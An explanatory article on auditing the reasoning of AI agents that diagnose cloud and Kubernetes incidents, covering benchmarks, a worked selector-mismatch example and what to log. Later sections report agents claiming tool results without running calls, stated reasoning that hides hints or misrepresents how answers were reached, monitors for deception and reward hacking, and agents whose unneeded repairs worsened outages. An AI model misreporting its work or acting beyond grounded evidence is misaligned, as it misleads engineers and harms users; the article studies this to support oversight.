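# Auditing the reasoning of AI agents that diagnose cloud incidents

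## How an AI agent diagnoses a cloud failure

Root cause analysis (RCA) traces the symptoms of a failure back to the fault that started it. In cloud computing, engineers do this during an incident, when a running service fails or degrades. They have long done it by hand, querying the system's data until one explanation fits. Since 2023, researchers and companies have also built AI agents for the job, in which a large language model chooses the queries, reads the results and names a cause. Some of these agents also apply a repair. To decide whether to trust a diagnosis, the engineer who receives it needs to know how the agent reached it.

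### Services, Pods and labels

Most large cloud applications consist of microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. OnlineBoutique, a demonstration shop that Google publishes, has 11, including one that serves the web pages and one that converts prices between currencies. TrainTicket, a railway booking system that researchers use for experiments, has 41. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 754 reproducible cloud failures, built on these two systems to test diagnostic agents. When one service needs another to answer a request, the first depends on the second. These dependencies form a graph, and much of root cause analysis consists of tracing a failure through it.

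Many such applications run on Kubernetes, open-source software that starts programs on a pool of machines and replaces them when they fail. A Pod is one running copy of a program. Each new Pod gets a new network address, so callers send requests to a Kubernetes Service, which has a stable name and distributes the requests over a set of Pods. Pods have tags called labels, such as app=currencyservice, and a Service's selector lists the labels a Pod must have to belong to the set.

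Kubernetes automatically compares Pods' labels with each Service's selector and keeps a list of the Service's endpoints, the network addresses behind it. According to the official Kubernetes documentation page *Endpoint slices*, the list covers every Pod that matches the selector. A Service in front of three copies of a web server should therefore show three addresses, as Kubernetes' *Debug Pods* explains. Kubernetes leaves out any Pod that lacks a required label, even if the Pod is healthy, and it does not treat an empty list as an error.

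### Telemetry, and why symptoms mislead

Engineers see a running system mostly through its telemetry, the data it emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for telemetry, divides this data into three kinds. Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate or processor use. Logs are timestamped messages from individual components, and they usually lack context such as where a call came from. A distributed trace records the path of one user request through several services. It consists of spans, one for each operation. Loading a web page, for example, might produce one span at the gateway, another in a backend service and a third in the database. Engineers get the system's configuration separately, for instance by querying Kubernetes for a Service's selector.

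An incident produces plenty of this data, but most of it concerns components that are healthy or that are failing only because something else failed. Engineers at Atlassian, a software company that runs hundreds of microservices, describe a typical sequence in an article for the CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. A database begins to throw errors at 15:24. Thirty seconds later the service that calls it starts to time out, and by 15:25 the frontend, the part that users see, is also returning errors. Users complain about the frontend, but the fault is two steps away along the dependency graph, and every service on the propagation path between them looks broken too.

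Faults also cross between layers of the system, so a mistake in a configuration file can surface as an application error. Wang, Yu and colleagues found that agents diagnosing failures in TrainTicket blamed the application services whose logs contained database errors, when the fault was in the database those services shared.

According to Atlassian, a human responder notices an unusual error rate on a metrics dashboard, searches the logs from the same minutes, opens individual traces, forms a hypothesis and tests it by working backward through the dependency graph. Senior engineers can do this in minutes, but everyone else takes much longer. Atlassian has automated part of the routine as a fixed sequence of steps, using statistical methods for the metrics and machine learning to group log messages with similar meanings. Its software flags anomalies in each kind of telemetry, groups those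 that occur within about five minutes of one another, follows the dependencies upstream and ranks the likely origins. The analysis runs once per incident, on data its designers chose beforehand. The main thing an agent adds is the ability to request more data when the first results are inconclusive, which Atlassian is now exploring.

### The agent's loop

The most common design is ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), published by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in 2022. The model first states its reasoning about what to examine next. It then specifies a tool call, which is a query or command with its arguments, such as a request for the frontend's error logs. Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result, called the observation, to the text the model reads in the next round. The cycle repeats until the model submits a diagnosis or reaches a limit. That limit was 20 rounds in both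 the main *Cloud-OpsBench* experiments and an earlier Microsoft study, *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). The ordered record of reasoning, calls and observations is called the agent's trajectory.

The model's information about the incident comes only from the opening report and its observations. Anything else in the diagnosis comes from general knowledge or guesswork.

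In one incident that Roy and colleagues gave to an agent running on GPT-4, a monitor had reported that a setting on a cluster, a group of machines, no longer matched the central server. The alarm was false if the cluster hosted no customers; otherwise, an engineer had to start a repair job. The report alone was not enough to tell which was true, so the agent looked up the procedure in an internal help article, adapted the article's sample database query and read the resulting table. Its first query sometimes failed, but the agent received the error message as an observation and corrected the query on the next attempt. It consistently recognised the false alarm. Identifying the need for a repair required filtering some rows out of the table, and the agent was unreliable at this, so engineers had to step in.

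ReAct suits this work because each result can change what the agent should check next. But in early trials, Roy and colleagues found that the agent would start troubleshooting without an overall plan, so they added a tool to make it draw one up first. Plan-then-execute designs build this step into the architecture. In the version that Wang, Yu and colleagues tested, a planner picks subgoals, a ReAct agent investigates them, and the planner revises the plan as evidence comes in. A written plan lets a reviewer see which of the intended checks never took place. However, a plan based on the first symptoms may direct the agent to the wrong part of the system. With the same model, GLM-5.1, in both designs, ReAct was more accurate on OnlineBoutique and plan-then-execute was more accurate on TrainTicket.

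In a controller-executor pair, one model directs the investigation and another does the detailed analysis, often by writing and running code. In the Microsoft prototype, a second model processed the results of database queries in Python and returned an answer in words. *RCAgent* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller at Alibaba that calls on "expert agents". One reads source code file by file, following references from each file to the next. Another analyses logs in chunks and has to copy out the lines that support each finding. The software discards a finding if those lines do not match the log.

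This division keeps bulky data out of the controller's prompt, which has limited length. It also makes review harder because the observations the controller receives are already another model's interpretations. If the second model's code drops the wrong rows, the mistake appears in the investigation as a fact, and only someone with both the code and the original table can find it.

### From research prototypes to products

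Roy and colleagues describe two of the first language-model systems for this task. One predicted a cause from an incident's title and description, and the other, RCACopilot, gathered data through procedures that engineers had written in advance for each type of incident. Neither model directed its own investigation, but RCAgent let the model choose its queries. It ran on Vicuna-13B, a small open model hosted on Alibaba's own hardware, because confidential production data could not be sent to an outside provider. Alibaba used it to diagnose failed jobs on a data-processing platform. Microsoft's study followed in 2024 and used the much stronger GPT-4, but on complex incidents its agent completed only one or two diagnostic steps before it reached the 20-round limit.

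Both models are long out of date, and agents of this kind are now commercial products. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 (AWS, 2026). The agent correlates telemetry with code and recent deployments, both in Amazon's cloud and outside it. AWS says the agent proposes fixes or applies them itself, and shares the hypotheses and observations behind its findings. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a product that the start-up NeuBird introduced in December 2026. According to NeuBird, the product puts an agent in the role of incident commander, the person who normally coordinates the response, and brings in humans when their judgment is needed.

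### A worked example: the currency service

In one *Cloud-OpsBench* case, the OnlineBoutique service that converts prices, currencyservice, receives no traffic. Wang, Yu and colleagues created the fault in a real Kubernetes cluster, confirmed that it had taken effect and stored the output of 12 diagnostic tools. An agent under test queries those stored results as though the system were live. It starts with a description of the visible failure that leaves out the faulty component.

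The investigation below is an illustration. The facts about endpoints, selector and labels come from the case, but the order of the calls and the results of the first two calls are invented.

1. The agent requests the frontend's error logs. They contain failed calls to currencyservice.
2. It lists the Pods that run currencyservice. All of them are up, with no recent restarts, so a crash is unlikely.
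3. It requests the endpoints of the currencyservice Service. The list is empty, which means that requests to the Service have nowhere to go.
4. It asks for a description of the Service. The selector requires two labels, app=currencyservice and env=production.
5. It lists the Pods again, this time with their labels. None of them has env=production.

The agent can now submit its diagnosis of a selector mismatch at currencyservice. The observations link this cause to the symptom, because no Pod matches the selector, so the Service has no endpoints and the frontend's calls fail. The official advice in *Debug Pods* is to take much the same route, checking for missing endpoints and then listing Pods by the labels the Service uses. The application's configuration file contains both the selector and the labels that new Pods receive, so reading it could replace the last two calls with one. The benchmark's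 scoring accepts either route. Five calls is a realistic length, since GPT-5 averaged 5.6 steps per OnlineBoutique case, including submitting the diagnosis.

The repair depends on the cause. Restarting the Pods, a common first step, would not help here because they would come back with the same labels. Someone has to add the label to the Pods or remove the requirement from the selector. The right fix depends on whether the mistake was in the Pods' labels or in the selector, and none of the five calls shows which.

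### What auditing the reasoning means

Auditing an agent's reasoning means checking its tool calls, observations, inferences and omissions before acting on its diagnosis. A valid tool call can still query the wrong thing. For example, Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and a request for currencyservice's endpoints in the wrong namespace would also return an empty list, which at a glance looks the same as the third result above. The reviewer checks observations by comparing what each tool returned with what the agent later reports. Inferences need a separate check because an agent can draw a wrong conclusion from correct data. The result of the second call makes a crash unlikely, but a running program can still refuse every connection.

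Omissions are harder to spot because the trajectory contains no trace of them. Suppose the agent had stopped after the fourth call. An empty endpoint list and a selector with an extra condition strongly suggest a mismatch, so the agent might well have submitted the correct answer without ever looking at the Pods' labels. That diagnosis would be ungrounded, meaning that it names the right cause without evidence connecting it to the symptom.

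The agent's stated reasoning is part of what a reviewer checks, but it is not evidence in itself, because a model's explanation of its steps may not match what produced its answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues leave the stated reasoning out of their scoring and judge an investigation by its calls and observations. Roy and colleagues point out about the cluster alarm that if a tool skipped the diagnostic steps and still gave the right answer, an engineer would still have to carry out those steps to verify it.

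## Why the diagnosis alone is not enough to act on

By late 2026, the best agents name the faulty component in most test cases. But a wrong diagnosis usually looks as plausible as a right one, and even with the correct component name, an engineer may not know what to do about it. The next step is a change to a running system, so a mistake can do further damage as well as waste time.

### How accurate the agents are

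In the most recent study, *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (October 2026), Bi, Zhang and colleagues gave agents the recorded telemetry from 90 failures in eight public datasets and asked for a ranked list of root causes. Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, ranked a correct answer first in 87.0% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol, 86.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 68.9% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. Random guessing would score 5.5%. On mid-range models, five agents that researchers had designed specifically for root cause analysis averaged between 16% and 53%, while Codex and two other simple set-ups averaged 65–77%. The study left out Anthropic's Fable and Opus models because of their cost, so it may understate what the strongest agents can do.

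An engineer can't tell from an average which answers to distrust, and asking the agent again helps less than expected. Bi and colleagues ran some configurations three times. With Luna, about a third of the cases came out right in some runs and wrong in others, so a second run would often have shown that the answer was uncertain. With Sol, only 7–8% of cases varied. Sol was the stronger and more reliable model, but most of the cases it got wrong in any one run it also got wrong in the other two.

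Agents also earned credit for naming the right service, Pod or node (a machine in the cluster), even if they got the cause wrong. In the currency service example, an agent that blamed a crash in currencyservice would have earned the same mark as one that found the selector mismatch, but the crash diagnosis would have led someone to restart healthy Pods.

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) had set a stricter test in May. They created 90 failure scenarios in live Kubernetes applications and asked each agent to diagnose the fault in its own words, then repair it. A language model graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether it located the original fault, described it concretely and got its extent right. A diagnosis needed at least seven yeses to pass. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude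 Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 72.6% of the time.

Clark and colleagues then added brief, low-impact disturbances to the previously quiet system. These were unrelated to the failure, such as a different Pod restarting, and they happen all the time in production systems. Claude Code's pass rate dropped to 62.6%, and every other agent's fell too.

Most agents also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks had not covered. One problem simulated a disk that sometimes returns read errors. Claude Code and Stratus, a research agent built for incident response, each tried it three times. They blamed the application's error handling, and neither proposed checking the disk in any run. An engineer who trusted that diagnosis would have looked for a bug in the wrong layer of the system.

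Agents also made many errors on other benchmarks from the same period. In *ITBench* (Jha et al., 2025), they resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. *ITBench-AA*, a newer test from Artificial Analysis and IBM, uses the same data, and a model has to identify the components responsible for a Kubernetes failure. Frontier models scored below 50% when it launched on 27 May 2026. Models have improved since then, and current ones would probably do better on this test and SREGym.

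Agents struggle most when incidents overlap. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) put agents in charge of live applications and injected about 60 faults in an hour. Around six were active at any time, and each lasted four to twelve minutes. The agents received only a stream of alerts, which they had to sort into incidents. They earned credit, in order, for matching alerts to a fault, locating its source and repairing it. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules with no language model came second with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. This was a stress test, much busier than a typical production hour, and it used the relatively cheap models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With only five faults per run, a ReAct agent on Kimi K2.5 scored 38.9, compared with 25.4 under the full load.

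### Correct answers without the evidence

Some answers counted as correct in such tests are ungrounded. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "ungrounded diagnosis" in June and measured how common such diagnoses are across 500 failures and 11 frontier models.

To check an agent's reasoning, Fang and colleagues needed to know how each fault had really spread. After a production incident, engineers reconstruct that path backward from the symptoms, and more than one cause may fit what they see. Fang and colleagues worked with faults that researchers had injected on purpose, so they knew where each one started. They could trace its effects forward, one step at a time, to the symptom that an agent would see first. This method, which they call forward verification, produces a reference path to compare with the agent's account.

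*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) is a 2 May snapshot of 500 cases, and the final set may differ. Each case includes a record of the injected fault, telemetry from before and during the failure, and a graph of how the fault spread between services. TrainTicket accounts for 314 cases, a hotel reservation system for 132 and OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop for 54. The longest path in a case runs through three or four services on average and nine at most.

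On average, the 11 models recovered the exact set of root causes in 20.7% of cases. Some cases have more than one faulty service, so an agent can find a real fault and still miss the full set. The agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but they connected that service to the symptom through a verified path in only 61.5%. Nearly one in five of the diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a valid explanation of how it caused the symptom.

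Naming a real fault is not enough, partly because a system can contain several faults and only some of them explain the incident. In one SREGym scenario, a scheduling mistake keeps a monitoring component from starting while a wrong network port breaks a service that users depend on. A diagnosis that names the monitoring component identifies a real fault, but fixing it would not help the users whose requests are failing. The engineer needs the path from cause to symptom to know which repair to make first.

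A correct diagnosis can also be lucky. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that a label for the final cause cannot distinguish reasoning based on evidence from "keyword luck". An agent that blames the database whenever it sees database errors will often be right, but its record of correct answers is little evidence that it will correctly diagnose an incident in which the same errors have another source.

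A model that identifies the faulty service more often does not necessarily explain better how the fault spread. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with two models on 500 TrainTicket failures. The agent named a correct service in 79.2% of cases with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also compared the links in the agent's reported propagation paths with the true ones, using a score that penalises both missing and invented links and reaches 1 for a perfect match. Among correct diagnoses, Qwen scored 0.66 and Claude 0.67.

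This result has some limits. The agents wrote the path at the end of the investigation, so a low score may partly reflect a poor summary. Seven of the eight authors also worked on *OpenRCA 2.0*, so the two studies are not independent. Both models predate the ones that scored highest in October.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to the repair

SREGym is useful here because its agents had to fix the failure after diagnosing it. Nobody told them whether the diagnosis was right. Clark and colleagues then checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy again. These are the results without added disturbances:

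| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

Across all the agents, with and without disturbances, repairs succeeded 68–89% of the time after a correct diagnosis. After a wrong one, the success rate was 25–46 percentage points lower.

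Clark and colleagues conclude that a correct diagnosis helps guide the repair. That is plausible, but the gap between cases with correct and wrong diagnoses probably exaggerates the effect, because the comparison cannot separate the harm done by a wrong diagnosis from the difficulty of the case. An agent that cannot diagnose a disk fault might have failed to repair it even if it had been given the correct diagnosis.

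A correct diagnosis does not guarantee that an agent will choose the right repair in time. In one SRE-Marathon run, a service had received a bad software version and needed a rollback. Claude Code identified the service but first tried two configuration changes that had no effect, then a patch that the safety controls rejected. It reached the rollback two minutes before the fault was scheduled to end, too late for the repair to take effect. An engineer therefore has to review the proposed action as well as the diagnosis.

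### How one misreading spreads

A misdiagnosis can do damage beyond the first failed repair, because each step of an investigation depends on the ones before it. One of Bi and colleagues' cases shows how a misdiagnosis can start. The Service in front of an application's inventory component selected no Pods, the same fault as in the currency service example. Inventory no longer received any requests, so it reported no errors. The errors appeared in cart, a service that called inventory, where the error rate rose from 0.017 to 0.325.

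Bi and colleagues gave this case to several agents, all running on GPT-6 Luna with access to the same data. FoA, which follows written troubleshooting procedures, selected a generic one with no step for reading logs and blamed cart in its first round. mABC followed the chain of calls from the alert and also stopped at cart. Codex compared every component before and during the failure, found log lines about refused connections to inventory, and named the right service. The agents' answers differed because they chose to read different data.

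Once an agent suspects a cause, it tends to keep investigating that cause. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents in SREGym treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure they had to explain. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the true cause but dismissed it because it did not fit the disturbance the agent was pursuing. Lu and colleagues examined 154 failed investigations by hand. In 28% of those by Sonnet 4.6 and 35% of those by Qwen, the agent had kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it. *STAR*, a framework for repairing faulty diagnoses, addresses the same problem, in which an early error carries through the analysis and makes the conclusion wrong.

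Until somebody acts on the diagnosis, the error exists only in the trajectory, and a new investigation could start from the same data. The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose the agent restarts cart. This is a realistic choice, because the type of command that restarts services made up 29–40% of the changes that Claude Code and Codex made in SREGym.

1. The restart replaces cart's Pods. In the recorded case, the log of one old Pod contained a strong clue, because lines about refused connections to inventory had jumped from 43 before the fault to 609 during it. Kubernetes does not keep the logs of deleted Pods, so this comparison survives only if a separate system has stored them.
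2. Cart handles few requests while it restarts, so its error count drops for a moment. A hasty check could mistake this for recovery.
3. The errors return, because the inventory Service still selects no Pods. The agent investigates again and finds that cart changed shortly before the latest errors began. That is a standard reason to suspect a component, but here the change is the agent's own restart.
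4. The agent now has what looks like stronger evidence against cart. It rolls cart back to an older version, which adds a second unnecessary change and may introduce a fault of its own.

After two such rounds, the telemetry reflects both the original failure and the attempted repairs. Anyone who takes over needs to know what the agent did, and when, to separate the two. Wrong diagnoses also lead to more repair attempts. In SREGym, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one.

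Tian and colleagues found that an agent's intervention can leave users worse off than no intervention. They added up the requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds and compared the total with that of a run in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, four methods raised the total to between 124% and 151% of the untouched run's. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods lowered it to between 77% and 94%. These figures are averages over only three runs, one per application, and they do not show how much of the harm came from misdiagnosis. The method with the worst total was one of the better ones at locating faults.

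In production, people may join only after the agent has failed. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* predicts an incident in which agents meet a problem too complex for them, try to fix it and make it worse. The engineers who arrive later have to understand both the original failure and the agents' actions, possibly while the agents are still making changes. This scenario is a forecast, but it follows from giving agents permission to act without approval.

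### The case for judging by recovery alone

A serious argument against focusing on agents' reasoning is that users want the service back and do not care whether anyone understood the fault first. Boris Tane, an entrepreneur whose proposal prompted the *Surfing Complexity* post, wants agents to respond first to every alert and call a person only when stuck. Review would slow them down. In Bi and colleagues' tests, one agent on GPT-6.1 Sol took 45 seconds per case, and few engineers could check its queries in that time.

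SREGym supports this view. Agents repaired 22–62% of failures after a wrong diagnosis, and a repair counted only if the fault itself was gone. With no added disturbances, about one in five of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, as did three in ten of those by Stratus with Sonnet 4.6. Clark and colleagues found that the agent sometimes recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without knowing why. In other cases, it dropped its first explanation and tried another after seeing that the failure persisted, which it could learn from the live system but not from writing a diagnosis.

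Trial and error works best when a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to undo. Clark and colleagues credit Stratus's high repair rate to a mechanism that reverses an unsuccessful change before the agent tries another. This also limits how much failed changes compound, since each new attempt starts close to the original state. Restarting one copy of a program that stores no data usually meets both conditions, but deleting records or moving traffic to a different database may not.

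Acting on a diagnosis also depends on a reliable test of recovery. SREGym's researchers knew what they had broken and could check it directly. In production, the agent may have only the alert to go by, and an alert can stop while the fault remains. Clark and colleagues report that in 8 of 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, a simple loop of Pod restarts could silence the alert without fixing the defect, so a team that checked only the alert would have counted all eight as successes.

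The time available to the agent also matters. SREGym's agents had up to 30 minutes, enough for several attempts. In SRE-Marathon, faults overlapped and lasted at most 12 minutes, and almost no repairs succeeded in time. An agent has less chance to learn from its mistakes when every minute of an outage is expensive or when several faults produce similar symptoms.

When a failure is minor, the remedy is safe and the health check is dependable, an engineer can often let the agent try its fix and review the reasoning afterwards. If any of these conditions isn't met, the engineer can't rely on recovery to test the diagnosis, because they have to decide whether to act before they see the result. The main evidence they have at that point is the agent's trajectory.

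An agent's reasoning does contain useful warnings that its diagnosis may be wrong. Lu and colleagues labelled flaws in 684 investigations of 57 failures, by six agents running on Qwen 3.5 Plus and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. They looked for 11 types of flaw, such as ignoring contrary evidence or failing to compare with data from before the incident. Investigations that reached a wrong answer had 3.29 types on average, compared with 0.71 for those that reached a correct one. A reviewer in a live incident should expect a weaker signal, because the researchers judged each investigation against the evidence that a known fault should have produced, and the reviewer does not yet know the fault. Some correct diagnoses also came from flawed investigations, so an audit that rejects every imperfect investigation would reject some sound conclusions and delay repairs.

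## What to record during the investigation

A reviewer can only find such flaws if the record contains the agent's queries, the results and the agent's conclusions. Cloud-OpsBench (Wang et al.) stored each trajectory as a list of tool calls paired with the observations they returned. That was enough to score agents against a known fault, but a live incident needs a fuller record.

### The contents of the record

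| What to record | What a reviewer cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| The opening report and any messages from people | Whether someone's suggestion steered the agent |
| Each tool call, with its arguments | Whether the agent queried the right component and period |
| The time of each call | Whether an observation came before or after a restart or other change |
| The raw observation | Whether the agent reported the result accurately |
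| Any code the agent ran, with its output | Whether the code dropped or miscalculated data |
| The hypothesis behind each call | Whether the agent was testing an explanation or just browsing |
| A link from each claim to an observation | Which parts of the diagnosis are guesses |
| Model and prompt versions | Whether the agent's past results still apply to it |

The software that executes the tool calls should write the log, because a model's own account of its calls can be false. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0–42.5% of runs. This happened mainly because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the surrounding software accepted the answer and never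 executed the call. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and better software would prevent much of this. People reading the answers often missed the problem. In a sample of 100 runs, the majority of three annotators accepted eight answers from agents that had called no tool.

The log should also include the arguments as executed, which can differ from those the model wrote. For example, a tool might fill in a default namespace. To measure the effect of a wrong argument, Gurram intercepted the first call in some runs and changed one value, such as London to Manchester. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% across 1,085 pairs of runs. A reviewer with only the model's version of the call would see a request for London and could not explain the wrong temperature.

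For 12,673 of the runs, only the final answer and the number of steps remained, so Gurram could check the values in the answers but not how the agents had obtained them. This partial check was more lenient, passing 49.4% of 1,040 runs with full logs, compared with 41.5% for the complete check.

Raw observations often can't be recovered later, since a Pod's logs may disappear with the Pod and an endpoint list changes as soon as someone fixes the selector. If software shortens a result before the model reads it, the log should contain the full result and mark where it was cut. When several agents cooperate, the log should also include each agent's inputs, because information can get lost between agents.

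A simple way to record the purpose of each query is to have the agent state it in the call. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) added a required "reasoning" argument to every tool, so that its diagnostic agents had to justify each query. A team could extend this argument to include a structured list of competing hypotheses.

With a complete log, ordinary code can do part of the audit. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a program that replays an agent's trajectory and checks its tools, targets, arguments, execution receipts and resulting changes. The program does not read the model's reasoning or use a reviewer model. In controlled tests, it showed that agents sometimes retrieved relevant information but acted without the decisive evidence.

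### A sample record for the currency service

The record below covers the five calls in the currency service investigation. The tool names come from Cloud-OpsBench, but the times, the namespace and the first two results are invented. A header would give the opening report and the exact versions of the model, prompt and tools.

| Time | Call | Observation (excerpt) | Hypothesis being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
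| 10:02:11 | 1. GetErrorLogs(service_name=frontend, namespace=shop) | Calls to currencyservice failed | The frontend's errors come from a service it calls |
| 10:02:19 | 2. GetResources(type=pods, namespace=shop) | currencyservice running, 0 restarts | currencyservice crashed |
| 10:02:26 | 3. GetResources(type=endpoints, name=currencyservice, namespace=shop) | No addresses | Requests cannot reach the Pods |
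| 10:02:34 | 4. DescribeResource(type=service, name=currencyservice, namespace=shop) | Selector: app=currencyservice, env=production | The selector excludes the Pods |
| 10:02:41 | 5. GetResources(type=pods, namespace=shop, show_labels=true) | app=currencyservice, no env=production | The selector excludes the Pods |

Each excerpt would link to the full stored result. A second table connects the diagnosis to the calls:

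| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The currencyservice Service has no endpoints | Call 3 |
| Its selector requires env=production | Call 4 |
| No currencyservice Pod has that label | Call 5 |
| The missing endpoints explain the frontend's errors | Inference from calls 1 and 3 |
| The mistake is in the Pods' labels and not in the selector | None |

If the agent recommends adding the label to the Pods, the engineer can see from the last row that the recommendation depends on a guess. In the ungrounded version of this diagnosis, which stops after call 4, the third row would also contain "None".

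### Why stated reasoning cannot be the record

A team needs to record more than the model's stated reasoning, because that reasoning can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and justify it afterwards. It may need to write text to solve the problem, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or its choice of words may encode information that a reader cannot see.

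Researchers have a different test for each of the three problems. They plant a hint and check whether the reasoning mentions it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops. No single test catches all three. Davies and Bearman found that, as of mid-October 2026, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reported a full set of such tests for its models.

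The hint test has the most data. Researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours one option. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

In March, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Rates of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. The figures depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment, and three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

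Young also compared the models' working text with the answers they showed users. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The explanation at the end of an incident report is therefore a poor substitute for the full reasoning.

An agent can encounter many hints during an incident. If an engineer writes "probably the database again" in the incident channel, the agent may follow the suggestion and then present the database as its own finding. A reviewer who has the message can at least see where the idea may have come from. These rates come from multiple-choice questions, which differ greatly from a cluster investigation, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

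An agent's conclusion sometimes does not follow from its written reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) tested agents in a poker simulator that had a known correct action for every decision. In about a third of the interpretable errors by Anthropic's Haiku, the agent estimated the inputs correctly, restated its own rule and then drew a conclusion that contradicted the rule. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such mistakes from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. A reviewer who only compares the agent's action with its stated conclusion would miss these errors.

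Many teams cannot save the full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers a mode that returns the raw reasoning, while OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries. Google shows the full text in its console but returns only a cryptographically signed token to programs. A team that runs its own agent can always log the tool calls and observations, because they pass through its software.

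### What monitors of written reasoning can detect

Stated reasoning is still worth saving where it is available. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered questions about what another model had done. One question was whether a planted hint had influenced the other model's answer. The monitor did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final outputs.

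However, Astra's reasoning was less informative than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was one of the two strongest models in Bi and colleagues' tests, so the problem affects some of the best diagnostic agents. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, sometimes almost nothing. In two of the test sets, the gap remained even when Astra wrote at length. The planted change shifted its answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. But Astra's actions and final outputs gave monitors more information than Sol's did.

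Specialised monitors detect some problems well and others poorly. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to answer questions about a piece of reasoning, such as whether it shows a particular kind of deception. The model's score is the share of true cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, on a scale of 0 to 100. Flipping a coin would score 25. On narrowly worded questions, OwlSight scored 89 for hallucination, 49 for deception and 18 for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). Its average over 11 categories was 70, close to the 68 of the best general-purpose model tested, Qwen3.8-Flash. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 53.

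The hallucination score looks promising for diagnosis, but OwlSight's only inputs are the task and the reasoning. Without tool outputs, it cannot check whether a log line the agent quotes is in the log. Also, none of its 11 categories is specific to root cause analysis.

Late influences are also harder for monitors to detect. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark in which hints that mainly changed the final answer were harder to detect than conditions that shaped the intermediate steps. In an incident, an engineer's remark that leads the agent to choose between two suspected causes at the end might leave little sign in its reasoning.

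### Reading the model's internal activations

Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses these activations to predict something about the model's behaviour.

Several studies have probed the activations of agents that use tools. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to detect when a tool call was necessary, even when the agent failed to make one. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) used probes to detect tool-calling errors, including types of error absent from the training data. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) took readings from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each tool action, after using a sparse autoencoder to convert the activations into features that are easier to interpret.

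Probes might also show when an agent settled on a diagnosis. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which probes showed that models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. This signal could warn that an agent had settled on a service as the cause before reading that service's logs, or had stopped investigating when it needed another query.

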